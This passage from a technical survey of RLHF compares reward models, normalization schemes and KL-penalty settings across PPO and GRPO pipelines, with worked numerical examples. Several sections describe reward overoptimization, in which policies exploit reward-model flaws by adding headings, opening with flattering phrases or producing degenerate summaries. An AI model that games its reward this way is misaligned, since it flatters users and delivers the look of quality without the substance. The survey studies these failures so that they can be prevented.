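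| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | PPO: average of all tests | PPO: grade-school math | PPO: AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

The RewardBench scores span almost 19 points, while the PPO averages span 1.2. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. But the choice of reward model did matter for particular skills, as the last two columns show. One 70-billion-parameter model gave the best mathematics score and the other gave the best chat score, differences that largely disappear in the average.

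The link is weak partly because accuracy measures only which response scores higher, while PPO also depends on the size of the gap. A reward model could rank "750 g" above "700 g" for the flour question and still score any answer with headings one point too high. Test pairs that compare right answers with wrong ones would not reveal that error, but PPO would train the policy to exploit it by adding headings.

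How far a policy moves from the SFT model also matters. Best-of-16 chooses only among responses sampled from the SFT model, so its KL divergence from that model is at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. PPO can move much farther from the kind of response in the test pairs.

### Newer benchmarks and policies

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tested the link on a larger scale. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling.

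With PPO, reward model scores were much less closely related to policy performance. Malik and colleagues trained Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model with 17 different reward models. The lowest-scoring ones gave worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the level of Tülu 3's DPO model (60.3, up from 54.1 after SFT). Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy at all. These had started from a different model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct. Policies also did worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise copying the recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading the model itself. Because they reported each run's best checkpoint, their results don't show how quickly the policies declined afterward.

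*R-Align* (2026) also finds a weak link, in a study of reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The models' accuracy on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the policies they trained. This probably understates the value of accuracy, because the models all scored in a narrow range, from 73% to 76%. A score that also accounts for the logic of the written reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its test of agreement with individual users' preferences predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do. In both papers, the developers of the new measure also chose the downstream tests.

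### What Tülu 3 and Rufus-Air left untested

The Tülu 3 team trained its reward model once and did not tune it, relying on the result from Ivison and colleagues. That saved computing power, but the evidence came from four reward models and one older policy. It shows that RewardBench is a poor guide for choosing a reward model, not that all reward models work equally well. The labeling errors that Wang and colleagues corrected changed how PPO behaved, and Malik and colleagues found large losses from a mismatched starting model. A poor PPO result with an untuned reward model could therefore be due to the reward model as much as the algorithm.

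For Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, without further training. Their ablations varied the prompts but not the reward model. It scores 78.4 on RewardBench 2 overall but only 50.0 on following precise instructions, which fits their finding that it could not reliably judge prompts with complex constraints. Another model in the same series, built on Llama 3.1, scores 84.1 and 66.3. Both come from a different model family than Rufus-Air's GLM policy, and this kind of mismatch hurt PPO in experiments by Malik and colleagues. The policy's chat scores still rose despite the mismatch. Repeating the final stage with a reward model trained from Rufus-Air's own SFT checkpoint on the same preference data would show whether the mismatch limited the gain.

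## Normalizing rewards and advantages in PPO and GRPO

A reward model's scores have no natural zero or unit. When Chang and colleagues scored several preference datasets with one public reward model, the chosen responses averaged 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another. Retraining also shifts the scores. Huang and colleagues trained their 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with four seeds, and its average score on the same validation data had a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds. PPO's advantages depend on these scores, so most pipelines rescale the scores, the advantages or both. The ablations disagree about how to do this, partly because "normalization" refers to operations on quite different quantities.

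### What each adjustment does to a batch

Suppose four responses score 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 5.0. Their mean is 2.0 and their standard deviation, σ, is 1.77.

| Treatment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, r | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| Scaling: r / σ | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 2.83 |
| Normalization: (r − mean) / σ | −0.85 | −0.57 | −0.28 | 1.70 |
| Normalization, then clipping at ±1 | −0.85 | −0.57 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
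| Whitening that keeps the mean: (r − mean) / σ + mean | 1.15 | 1.43 | 1.72 | 3.70 |

Scaling and normalization preserve the order of the responses and the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores. Clipping does not, because once D reaches the limit, a higher score no longer increases its clipped value. "Whitening" is another name for normalization, and the version in the last row is an option in the N+ pipeline.

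To compute advantages, PPO first takes the change in expected reward at each token,

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where V(s_t) is the estimate just before token t and r_t is the reward at that token. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds the later changes with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …

A correct three-token answer might have a reward of 1, no KL penalty, and value estimates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 before its three tokens. The estimates rise by 0.1 and then 0.3, and the reward is 0.1 above the last estimate, so the advantages at λ = 1 are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Advantage whitening then subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. If these three tokens were the whole batch, the whitened advantages would be 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37. The update would lower the third token's probability even though its original advantage was positive.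 In a real batch of good and bad responses, the mean is closer to zero and fewer advantages change sign.

Value clipping acts on the value model's own training. The usual loss is

max[ (V − R)², (V_old + clip(V − V_old, −ε, ε) − R)² ]

where R is the return the model should predict and V_old is its estimate when the batch was new. If V_old is 1.0, R is 3.0 and ε is 0.2, an estimate that has already moved to 1.5 gets the loss for 1.2, which is 3.24 instead of 2.25. That loss does not change if the estimate moves further toward 3.0, so one batch can't pull the value model far.

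### PPO-max and the advice not to mix

Zheng and colleagues tested these adjustments on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese-language policy. Their plain PPO run collapsed into a few response patterns. Its training losses stabilized and its reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the responses better. The responses also grew longer, and their perplexity fell.

Scaling the rewards did not visibly change this pattern. Normalizing and clipping them steadied training for a while, but with a tight limit of δ = 0.3 the warning metrics kept climbing, and Zheng and colleagues inferred that a longer run would collapse too. Looser limits let the policy reach higher rewards later in training, but the higher rewards did not mean better results with human evaluators. Strictly clipping the advantages worked much like clipping the rewards but was harder to tune, so they recommend adjusting the rewards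 instead.

They also tried combining adjustments, and two combinations converged. One scaled the rewards and clipped the value function. The other normalized and clipped the rewards and advantages and left the value function unchanged. Changing the advantages and the value function together produced conflicts, and they advise against mixing the methods.

PPO-max, the recipe built from the tests, normalizes and clips rewards using a running record of their mean and variance, then subtracts a KL penalty. The value model starts from the reward model and trains alone before PPO begins. The recipe also limits the size of each gradient, keeps only a small buffer of past responses, clips the value loss, and adds a loss on ordinary pretraining text to preserve general knowledge. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that invite harm, people preferred the trained policy 62% of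 the time and the SFT model 5% of the time. On requests for help, the figures were 44% and 30%.

PPO-max pairs normalized rewards with a clipped value loss, which is neither of the two combinations that converged, so the advice describes what worked in one setup and isn't a strict rule. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes the public training framework of that name, lists both reward normalization and advantage normalization among its stabilizing measures. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) contradicts the recommendation to adjust the rewards. It reports much better results from normalizing the advantages in each batch than from running reward normalization, as in PPO-max. The two conflicting studies both used PPO with a learned reward model, so neither the algorithm nor the type of reward explains the disagreement.

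### Keeping the probability ratio accurate

PPO's clip depends on ρ, the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which should be exactly 1 before the first update. Dropout switches off random parts of the network on each pass, so ρ can differ from 1 even when the weights are the same. For example, two passes might give a token probabilities of 0.30 and 0.39. PPO would then compute a ratio of 1.3, above the limit of 1.2, and if the token's advantage were positive, the clip would block its update before the policy had changed. The KL penalty would also include log 1.3, or 0.26, caused only by dropout. Huang and colleagues therefore turn dropout off during PPO, and also during SFT and reward model training for consistency.

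Large pipelines now have the same problem for another reason. They generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. Ettinger and colleagues multiply the loss for each token by the ratio of the training program's probability to the generating program's, up to a cap. Rufus-Air's network sends each token through a few of its many specialized parts, called experts, and the two programs can also choose different experts. Chang and colleagues record the choices made during generation and reuse them in training.

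The other PPO settings in N+ closely follow OpenAI's summarization project. The policy makes four passes over each batch of 512 summaries. The clipping limits for the probability ratio and the value model are both 0.2. The code does not split the batch, so it whitens advantages using a mean and standard deviation computed over all 512 summaries.

Huang and colleagues ran PPO with and without reward whitening. With whitening, the policy wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human references less often. Among summaries of similar length relative to the references, the two versions did about equally well.

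### Batch size and a reference model that moves

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) tests three additions to PPO on the HH-RLHF dialogues and on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. Plain PPO with a small batch beat the SFT model on HH-RLHF and CodeContest but did significantly worse on APPS. Advantage normalization stabilized training and improved results. Larger batches brought the biggest gains, especially on code, and on APPS they helped at every difficulty level.

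Larger batches also make normalization more reliable. If each response contributes one independent number, the mean of 32 responses has a standard error of 18% of the standard deviation, compared with 4% for 512. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human feedback with language models, reports that normalizing advantages within small minibatches made training unstable. Its PPO implementation instead normalizes across all 512 responses in a step. Zheng and colleagues normalized advantages within minibatches of 32 examples, which may be part of the reason they preferred to adjust the rewards.

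Increasing the batch size helps less once batches are large. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), PPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 57.5 to 59.1 with 8,192 responses per batch, and to 60.1 with 32,768. With 8,192 responses, sampling four or eight per question worked better than sampling one. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning model, found little dependence on batch size when training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, but worse results when each batch was split into more than two minibatches. These findings are compatible with the APPS result if small batches are harmful and very large ones add little.

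The third addition updates the reference model during training. After each update, the reference weights take a small step toward the policy's:

θ_ref ← a · θ_ref + (1 − a) · θ

The averaged reference brought further gains, and the paper's rationale is that a reference should keep up with a fast-changing policy. But with an averaged reference, the penalty limits the speed of drift more than the total drift from the SFT model, so it does not safeguard against slow overoptimization. At a = 0.99, if the policy's weights moved steadily in one direction, the policy would end up about 99 updates ahead of its reference, and the gap would then stop growing however far both had moved from the SFT model.

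### Where the value model starts

Pipelines usually initialize the value model as a copy of the reward model. Huang and colleagues do this because it improves the policy's first updates and reduces drift. The copy estimates values poorly at first because the reward model learned to give valid scores only at the end-of-sequence token. PPO gradually trains it to score every token.

Because of this mismatch, Zheng and colleagues tried starting the value model from the SFT model with a random output layer. Both versions converged to similar results. Training the value model alone before PPO made the start of training steadier, and they recommend this instead of gradually raising the learning rate.

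Two other groups found that the value model's starting point does matter. In preliminary AlpacaFarm experiments, starting it from the reward model worked much better for raising the proxy reward than starting it from the SFT model. The *Tulu 3* result is more surprising because its RLVR stage used no reward model scores. Starting the value model from a general reward model still gave the highest test score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and higher average scores. A model that has learned to tell good responses from bad ones apparently starts out better at predicting which solutions will pass a program's check.

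Zheng and colleagues checked whether training converged smoothly, AlpacaFarm measured the proxy reward that the policy was optimizing, and Tülu 3 measured accuracy on test problems. The Tülu 3 result is the best evidence of a real benefit, because a higher proxy reward alone could equally mean faster overoptimization.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, change the value model's output instead of its starting point. When a check returns 0 or 1, no correct estimate can lie outside that range, but an ordinary output layer can produce any number. They pass its output, z, through a function that cannot leave the range from R_min to R_max:

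V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) · (1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

Bounding the value model's output keeps its estimates within the reward range. With rewards of 0 and 1, an output of 0 becomes 0.5 and an output of 10 becomes 0.97. Without the bound, estimates left the range and training became unstable. On a larger set of 40,300 math problems, removing the bound slowed learning and lowered the score on AIME 2025. Value clipping only limits how far an estimate moves in one batch, so an estimate can still leave the range over many batches. The bound needs a known reward range, which a Bradley–Terry reward model does not have.

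Qi and colleagues also gave the value model the reference answer, which the policy never receives. This sped up learning and improved AIME scores on the large dataset. On a small dataset, the held-out score rose faster but started to fall earlier.

λ determines how much each advantage depends on the value model. N+ uses a λ of 0.95, so in the advantage of the first token of a 53-token summary, the last change, which contains the final score, has a weight of 7%. In a response of 10,000 tokens, that weight would be practically zero, and the value model's errors would dominate the early tokens' advantages. Qi and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 − 1/(0.4 · L) for a response of L tokens, which keeps the weight near 8% at any length.

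### Why newer recipes stopped dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's original advantage formula includes a division by the group's standard deviation. Olmo 3 leaves that out:

advantage = reward − group mean

Ettinger and colleagues removed the division because of what they call a difficulty bias. When nearly all responses to a question succeed or nearly all fail, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it inflates the advantages. The table shows the effect for 16 responses with rewards of 1 or 0.

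| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of a correct response, with division | Advantage of a wrong response, with division | Correct, without division | Wrong, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| 8 | 0.97 | −0.97 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 15 | 0.25 | −3.75 | 0.06 | −0.94 |

With division, the squared advantages in every row add up to 15, so a question that the policy almost never solves has as much influence as one it solves half the time. Without division, the sums are 0.94, 4.0 and 0.94, so the question solved half the time counts about four times as much as each of the others. Olmo 3 removed the division together with making several other changes to GRPO, so the final models' scores do not isolate its effect.

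Chang and colleagues did isolate it, in the stage that trains Rufus-Air to answer questions by searching the web. An LLM judge scores each final answer between 0 and 1, gives partial credit, and does not always give the same answer the same score twice. If k of G responses succeed and every success scores the same amount above every failure, the advantage of a success with division is

√( (G − k)(G − 1) / (k · G) )

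The result of this formula does not depend on the size of the reward gap. With 16 responses and one success, the normalized advantage is √(15 · 15 / 16) = 3.75 if the successful response scored 1 and the others 0. It is also 3.75 if one response scored only 0.1 above 15 equal ones, perhaps because the judge happened to score it slightly higher that time. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.94 and 0.094, so a tenfold difference in the reward gap remains a tenfold difference in the update.

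Such lopsided groups are common at this stage. Chang and colleagues kept only questions that the starting policy solved in one to three of eight attempts. If the policy solves a question one time in eight, it has about a 27% chance of exactly one success in 16 attempts.

They then ran the stage twice with only this setting changed. At matched points in training, the score on held-out questions rose from 55.8 to 64.8 without division and from 49.7 to 58.7 with it, and the run without division led every time. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, rose faster with division, but this did not improve the score. The six-point lead is good evidence against division at this stage, though it comes from one run of each kind and 200 held-out questions.

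Other studies suggest that the size of the benefit depends on the rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses finely graded rewards and gives the example of one group scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 and another scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives both groups the same advantages. Removing this division and multiplying all advantages by 6 made the training reward rise faster and peak higher, which shows better optimization but not necessarily better responses. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that the division destabilized training when rewards were tightly concentrated, and that training worked about equally well with or without it when rewards stayed spread out. In *Magistral*, normalizing within groups, within minibatches or not at all made no significant difference to scores or response length.

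Binary rewards limit how much dividing by the standard deviation can amplify advantages. In a group of 16 responses with rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation lies between 0.25 and 0.52 unless all the rewards are the same, so the division multiplies advantages by between 1.9 and 4. Graded rewards have no such limit, and a group whose scores differ by a hundredth can produce updates as large as a group split between success and failure. Rufus-Air's gain and *Magistral*'s null result therefore need not conflict. The case for dropping the division is strong for LLM judges and other graded rewards, but modest for pass-or-fail checks.

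### Normalizing the whole batch

PPO's advantage whitening uses one mean and one standard deviation for all prompts, so it avoids the extra weight that GRPO's division by a per-prompt standard deviation gives to very hard and very easy questions. Adam-type optimizers, which most of these pipelines use, scale each step by the size of recent gradients. They can offset a slow change in a factor common to the whole batch, but not factors that differ between prompts in the same batch. The evidence against dividing in GRPO is therefore not evidence against whitening in PPO.

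Qi and colleagues nevertheless found a problem with whitening. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve, reasoning that a sound method should bring the reward close to its maximum. Ordinary PPO collapsed, but training became stable when they limited the change in probability itself instead of the probability ratio. A ratio limit of 20% lets a token with probability 0.5 change by 0.1 but a token with probability 0.001 change by only 0.0002.

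Removing whitening left the training reward about the same, and the score on AIME 2025 held up better. As the policy nears the maximum reward, the true advantages shrink toward zero, which should make the updates shrink too. Whitening instead rescales the estimated advantages to a standard deviation of 1. If their standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.02, the multiplier rises from 2 to 50, and most of what it enlarges is estimation error.

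This result seems to contradict the APPS experiments, in which normalization helped. The stage of training is a likelier explanation than reward type, since a program can check solutions to both kinds of problem. The small-batch policy on APPS was getting worse and had much left to learn, while Qi's policy had little left to learn from its training problems. On the 40,300 problems, which the policy had not finished learning, removing whitening brought only a modest gain. Qi and colleagues recommend leaving it out by default, but they tested only mathematics and rubric-based rewards, and their recipe had other stabilizers. It is unclear whether PPO with an unbounded reward model can also do without whitening. Running PPO with and without it at several batch sizes, from an early checkpoint until the reward levels off, would help answer this.

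### Stable training can still overoptimize

Most of these measures give a better estimate of how to update the policy. Turning off dropout, enlarging the batch and starting with a better value model do not change which policy scores highest on the penalized objective. If the reward model overrates long answers, a more stable run can start producing them sooner.

Unlike advantage whitening, reward normalization can change the objective. PPO-max divides the reward by σ before it subtracts the KL penalty. Maximizing r/σ − β · KL leads to the same policy as maximizing r − σβ · KL, so with the σ of 1.77 from the example and a β of 0.05, the effective penalty coefficient on the raw scores is 0.088. If σ drifts during training, so does the effective penalty. Advantage whitening happens after the subtraction and scales the reward and the KL penalty together, so their balance stays the same. Clipping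 the reward removes the incentive to push a score past the limit, which gives some protection against extreme scores but none against a bias that earns a small bonus on every response.

In N+, two of the 1-billion-parameter runs overoptimized a flawed reward despite whitened advantages, value clipping, no dropout, a value model copied from the reward model, and a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Their KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85, so the penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from their reward. Both still ended with a higher penalized reward than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human references less than 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues inspected the outputs and found summaries with the words run together without spaces.

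*Investigating on RLHF methodology* describes a slower version of the same failure. Normalized advantages kept PPO stable for a long time, but the language model gradually deteriorated late in training. The paper proposes stopping early or lowering the learning rate once the reward has risen significantly.

The late decline in Qi's small experiment has a different cause, which is overfitting. The reward was a correct check of each answer, but the policy got worse on new problems after fitting its 1,460 training problems. More training problems can reduce overfitting, though they would not remove a reward model's errors. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, every adjustment could make training converge, but only a penalty on KL divergence or on the policy's entropy kept it stable for long. They recommend the KL penalty because the entropy term failed when they changed its clipping limit by 10%.

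## How tightly to hold the policy to its starting point

Normalization makes each update more accurate, while the KL penalty influences how far the updates together move the policy from its reference model. Researchers building open pipelines disagree about how strong the penalty should be. Zheng and colleagues found it critical to stable training, Lambert and colleagues kept it even when a program checked the answers, and Ettinger and colleagues removed it.

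### What the penalty costs, token by token

PPO pipelines usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token. For token t of a response, the cost is

β · [log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens)]

The reward model's score arrives only at the last token. In one summary that Huang and colleagues logged, the final token had a reward of 4.50 and every other token had only its KL penalty.

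Suppose the policy now tends to start its answer to the flour question with "Great question!" The probabilities below are invented, and β is 0.05.

| Token | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.40 | 0.170 |
| question | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.020 |
| ! | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.009 |
| 750 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.017 |
| g | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
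| End of sequence | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.34 | −0.017 |

The total penalty is 0.20, and nearly all of it comes from the first word. The last token's penalty is slightly negative because the policy is less likely than the reference model to stop there. Single tokens can have negative penalties, but the average over many of the policy's responses can't, because it equals β times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

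If the reward model overrates a friendly opening by half a point, and the reference model writes that opening in about 1% of answers, the exact solution of the penalized objective multiplies its odds by e^(0.5/β). The ideal policy then opens this way more than 99% of the time at β = 0.05 and about 11% of the time at β = 0.2. A stronger penalty also suppresses real gains in the same way.

The KL divergence can be split into two parts:

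KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −(entropy of π) − E[log π_ref(y|x)]

A KL penalty against the reference model rewards both varied responses and text to which the reference model assigns high probability. This discourages the policy from collapsing into a few patterns or drifting into improbable text. An entropy bonus alone rewards only variety and can make the drift worse.

### Early stopping, small steps and clipping

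Gao and colleagues found that penalized policies had no better gold reward than unpenalized ones at the same distance from the start, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. But early stopping ends the run at a chosen point without changing the objective, while a penalty changes the objective so that the policy settles where moving a little further would add as much penalty as proxy reward.

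The illustrative curve used earlier to explain overoptimization also shows how much the choice of β matters. In that example, proxy reward equals d, the square root of the KL divergence, and gold reward peaks at d = 2.7. The penalized reward is d − β · d², which is highest at d = 1/(2β). With β = 0.18, the policy would settle almost exactly at the gold peak. With β = 0.05, it would settle at d = 10, where gold reward is −1.5. Gold reward does not affect where the policy settles, so choosing β well requires a separate measure of quality. If the run ends before the policy settles, the penalty has mostly just slowed its movement away from the starting point.

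A low learning rate makes each step smaller but doesn't limit the total change, so a long enough run can still take the policy anywhere. PPO's clipping also limits only the change per batch. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.001 can pass 0.5 after 35 batches without ever exceeding the limit. Zheng and colleagues varied this limit and found that it had little effect on the results and did not stabilize training as the KL penalty did.

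Some newer recipes set limits that look much tighter, but a tight clip on long responses does not replace a limit on total drift. For Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues used Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that clips one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. They set the upper limit at 0.2% above 1. For a response of 10,000 tokens, the total log-probability can still rise by 20 before the clip takes effect.

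### Learned rewards: one coefficient, different outcomes

Anthropic earlier used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001 and saw no significant effect on training. Zheng and colleagues used 0.05, which clearly corrected the drift that their unpenalized runs had shown late in training. Response quality improved significantly while the KL divergence from the SFT model stayed near zero. That fits the steep early part of Gao's curve, where a small move away from the starting policy brings most of the available gain.

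Another ablation varied the penalty's weight. The looser the penalty, the higher the reward and the further the policy drifted from its starting point. Both real improvement and overoptimization would produce this pattern. The comparison used training measurements instead of human judgments, so it shows that the penalty controls drift but not which weight gives the best policy. Training was somewhat unstable at the start with every weight.

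Those early fluctuations disappeared only when Zheng and colleagues also changed the probability ratio in PPO. They compared each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the reference model, instead of under the recent policy that had generated the text. Together with the KL penalty, this was the tightest restraint in these experiments, and it gave their most stable training but a worse final policy.

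Huang and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.05 at every model size, and their repeated runs show that the same value can work very differently. Two runs overoptimized, both at the 1-billion-parameter size. The larger of their KL divergences was about 85. Since summaries had at most 53 tokens, the average log-ratio in that run was at least 1.6 per token, which means the typical token was about five times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model.

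The reward scale helps explain how the policies could move so far from their starting point. The 1-billion-parameter reward models gave the validation summaries an average score of 2.1 and a maximum of 8.3. If those scores roughly describe the range open to the policy, one that starts near the average can gain at most about 6.2 points. With a penalty of 0.05 per unit of KL divergence, it could diverge by up to 124 units before the penalty outweighed that gain. Guaranteeing a divergence below 20 would take a coefficient of about 0.31. A coefficient that high could also hold back policies that were improving, such as the best 6.9-billion-parameter model, whose summaries GPT-3.5 preferred to the human references nearly 80% of the time.

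Reward model size probably matters too, since the smallest ones agreed with GPT-3.5 far less often than the larger ones. The penalty limits how far the policy moves toward whatever the reward model favors, so a poor reward model needs a stronger penalty. A coefficient that works for one reward model is therefore weak evidence of what will work for another.

Lambert and colleagues ran two rounds of PPO against a learned reward. In the first, they trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and optimized an early SFT checkpoint that averaged 55.7 on their benchmarks. The average fell to 54.5 with a penalty coefficient of 0.0325 and to 55.5 with 0.05. The score fell less with the stronger penalty, but with one run at each value, the one-point difference is weak evidence at best.

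In the second round, they trained a reward model on a later preference mix and tried penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, with and without learning-rate warmup. PPO's average score was slightly below DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so they did little further tuning and drew no conclusion about which coefficient is best. The sweep can't show whether a better reward model would have favored a looser penalty.

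One alternative is to restrain something other than distance. Gradient regularization, which researchers applied to the N+ code in February 2026, subtracts a cost for the steepness of the objective. If J is the objective and θ stands for the policy's weights, training maximizes

J(θ) − (γ/2) · ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where γ sets the strength of the cost. This favors regions where small changes in the weights barely change the reward. The reasoning is that a score earned through a narrow quirk of the reward model may depend sharply on the weights, while one earned through generally better answers should depend on them less. A KL penalty treats useful and harmful movement alike, and this method tries to separate them. It sets no limit on total distance, however, and a flaw such as a small bonus for length may cover a wide, flat region.

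### Checkable rewards: Tülu 3's sweeps

A reward from a program has a ceiling, which was 10 points in Tülu 3's RLVR stage. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, a policy can solve it every time by writing only the reference model's correct answers, in their original proportions. The KL divergence of that policy is

log(1/p)

A policy that always solves a problem must diverge from the starting policy by at least the negative natural log of the starting policy's success rate. For a problem the starting policy solves half the time, that minimum is 0.69, and at β = 0.05 the penalty would be 0.03 points against a gain of 5. Even at a 1% success rate, the minimum is only 4.6 and the penalty 0.23 points. Coefficients in this range hardly discourage learning the task. They mainly discourage changes that the reward does not require, which happen because training a neural network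 on some answers also changes many others.

Lambert and colleagues first ran PPO separately on GSM8K, MATH and prompts with checkable constraints, using penalty coefficients of 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. Training rewards rose on all three tasks, and the best runs beat the starting model on the test for the task they were trained on. On GSM8K and MATH, a looser penalty did not necessarily bring higher rewards, contrary to the calculation above. A higher score on the trained task also did not always come with a higher average across all benchmarks.

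They then extended the range down to 0.001 on GSM8K, in their experiments on initializing the value model. With both kinds of initialization, the policies improved on the starting model. As the policies moved farther from it, average scores dropped significantly, which Lambert and colleagues call overoptimization. Training on one narrow task probably damaged other skills. The policy was not exploiting errors in a learned reward, because the reward was a correct check of a math answer.

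One experiment, again on GSM8K, compared checkable rewards alone with checkable rewards plus a reward model's score. Checkable rewards alone gave better GSM8K results, and adding the score made the averages noisier. The largest divergence came with the highest average score, an exception that Lambert and colleagues don't explain. It could be noise from a single run, or moving further from the starting point may have happened to help on other tasks. Either way, KL divergence is only a rough guide to how much damage a run has done.

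The starting model also mattered. An SFT model reached the same training reward on GSM8K as the stronger DPO model trained from it, but with a larger KL divergence at the same KL coefficient. One reason is that, by the log(1/p) formula, a problem the weaker model solves a quarter of the time needs a divergence of at least 1.39, twice the minimum for a problem the stronger model solves half the time. Starting from the stronger model usually gave better test scores too.

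The final runs combined all three kinds of prompt. At 8 billion parameters, the team tried coefficients up to 0.15 and settled on 0.05. The average score rose from 64.4 after DPO to 64.8, and GSM8K rose from 84.3 to 87.6, but the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Some other runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, but their losses elsewhere lowered the average. A training reward would not show these losses from drift.

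The report gives the 70-billion-parameter model's coefficient as 0.07 in a table caption and 0.7 in the text. The smaller value is more plausible because it lies within the range the team tested at 8 billion parameters. The caption may be wrong, though, since it also gives 0.07 for the share of training spent raising the learning rate, which the text puts at 0.1. For repeating the run, the released training configuration is a better source for both values.

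The result does not show which coefficient is right. The KL divergence stayed well below 1 throughout, so the penalty was less than 0.07 points under one reading and less than 0.7 under the other, compared with a reward of 10. Lambert and colleagues attribute the small divergence to the learning rate, which was a third of the 8-billion-parameter model's. In earlier attempts with a higher rate, the divergence could rise sharply at the start and clearly lower average scores. However, the final run only raised the average from 75.9 to 76.0 and left GSM8K at 93.5.

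### Recipes that dropped the penalty

Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 models with a version of GRPO that has no KL term. They removed the term to allow freer updates and report that this caused neither overoptimization nor unstable training. Removing it also saves computation, because the pipeline no longer runs the frozen reference model on every response. The final scores do not isolate the effect of this change or of Olmo 3's other changes to GRPO.

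The extended Olmo 3.1 run complicates the report of no overoptimization, because its AlpacaEval score fell while instruction following improved. A matched run with a penalty would help show whether chat quality declined or only the style changed.

Rufus-Air's KL coefficient varied by stage. Chang and colleagues set it to zero for reasoning, where programs checked the answers. That stage raised GPQA from 68.2 to 73.5, and the two AIME scores fell by less than three points, a drop within test noise. For coding they also began at zero, then raised the coefficient to 0.000001 as a safeguard when they lengthened the response limit. A coefficient that small has little effect unless the divergence is enormous.

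These runs were short. The coding checkpoint used for the next stage came from step 33, with eight weight updates per step. Runs that short are in effect stopped early, so they provide little evidence about what happens without a penalty over thousands of steps.

In the stage that trained the model to search the web, Chang and colleagues kept the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. Without it, the policy's entropy rose from 0.72 to 1.12. With it, entropy rose more slowly, to 0.94, and the score on held-out questions also rose. If these figures are in natural-log units per token, they are equivalent to choosing evenly among about 2.1 options at each token at the start, 3.1 without the penalty and 2.6 with it.

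This drift is the opposite of the collapse in Zheng's PPO runs, where responses became more predictable. The recipe had no entropy bonus, which would have made the search policy even more random. The comparison shows that the penalty restrained the policy's randomness, but not that it improved the answers, because Chang and colleagues give no validation score for the run without it.

The last stage used a learned reward model, where a KL penalty should matter most. Chang and colleagues report no KL coefficient for this stage. They relied on a length penalty, prompts that the reward model could score reliably, and a checkpoint from iteration 29. Benchmarks outside the stage's target moved by at most 1.3 points. Limited training can evidently protect other skills over a short run, though earlier attempts with other prompt sets damaged coding, instruction following and scientific reasoning.

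### Why the recipes disagree

| Pipeline and stage | Source of reward | KL coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets of RLHF I | Reward model | 0.05, and a sweep | Looser penalties gave higher reward and more drift |
| N+ | Reward model | 0.05 | Two 1B runs overoptimized |
| Tülu 3, first PPO test | Reward model | 0.0325 and 0.05 | 54.5 and 55.5, from 55.7 |
| Tülu 3, second PPO test | Reward model | 0.01 to 0.05 | Slightly below DPO |
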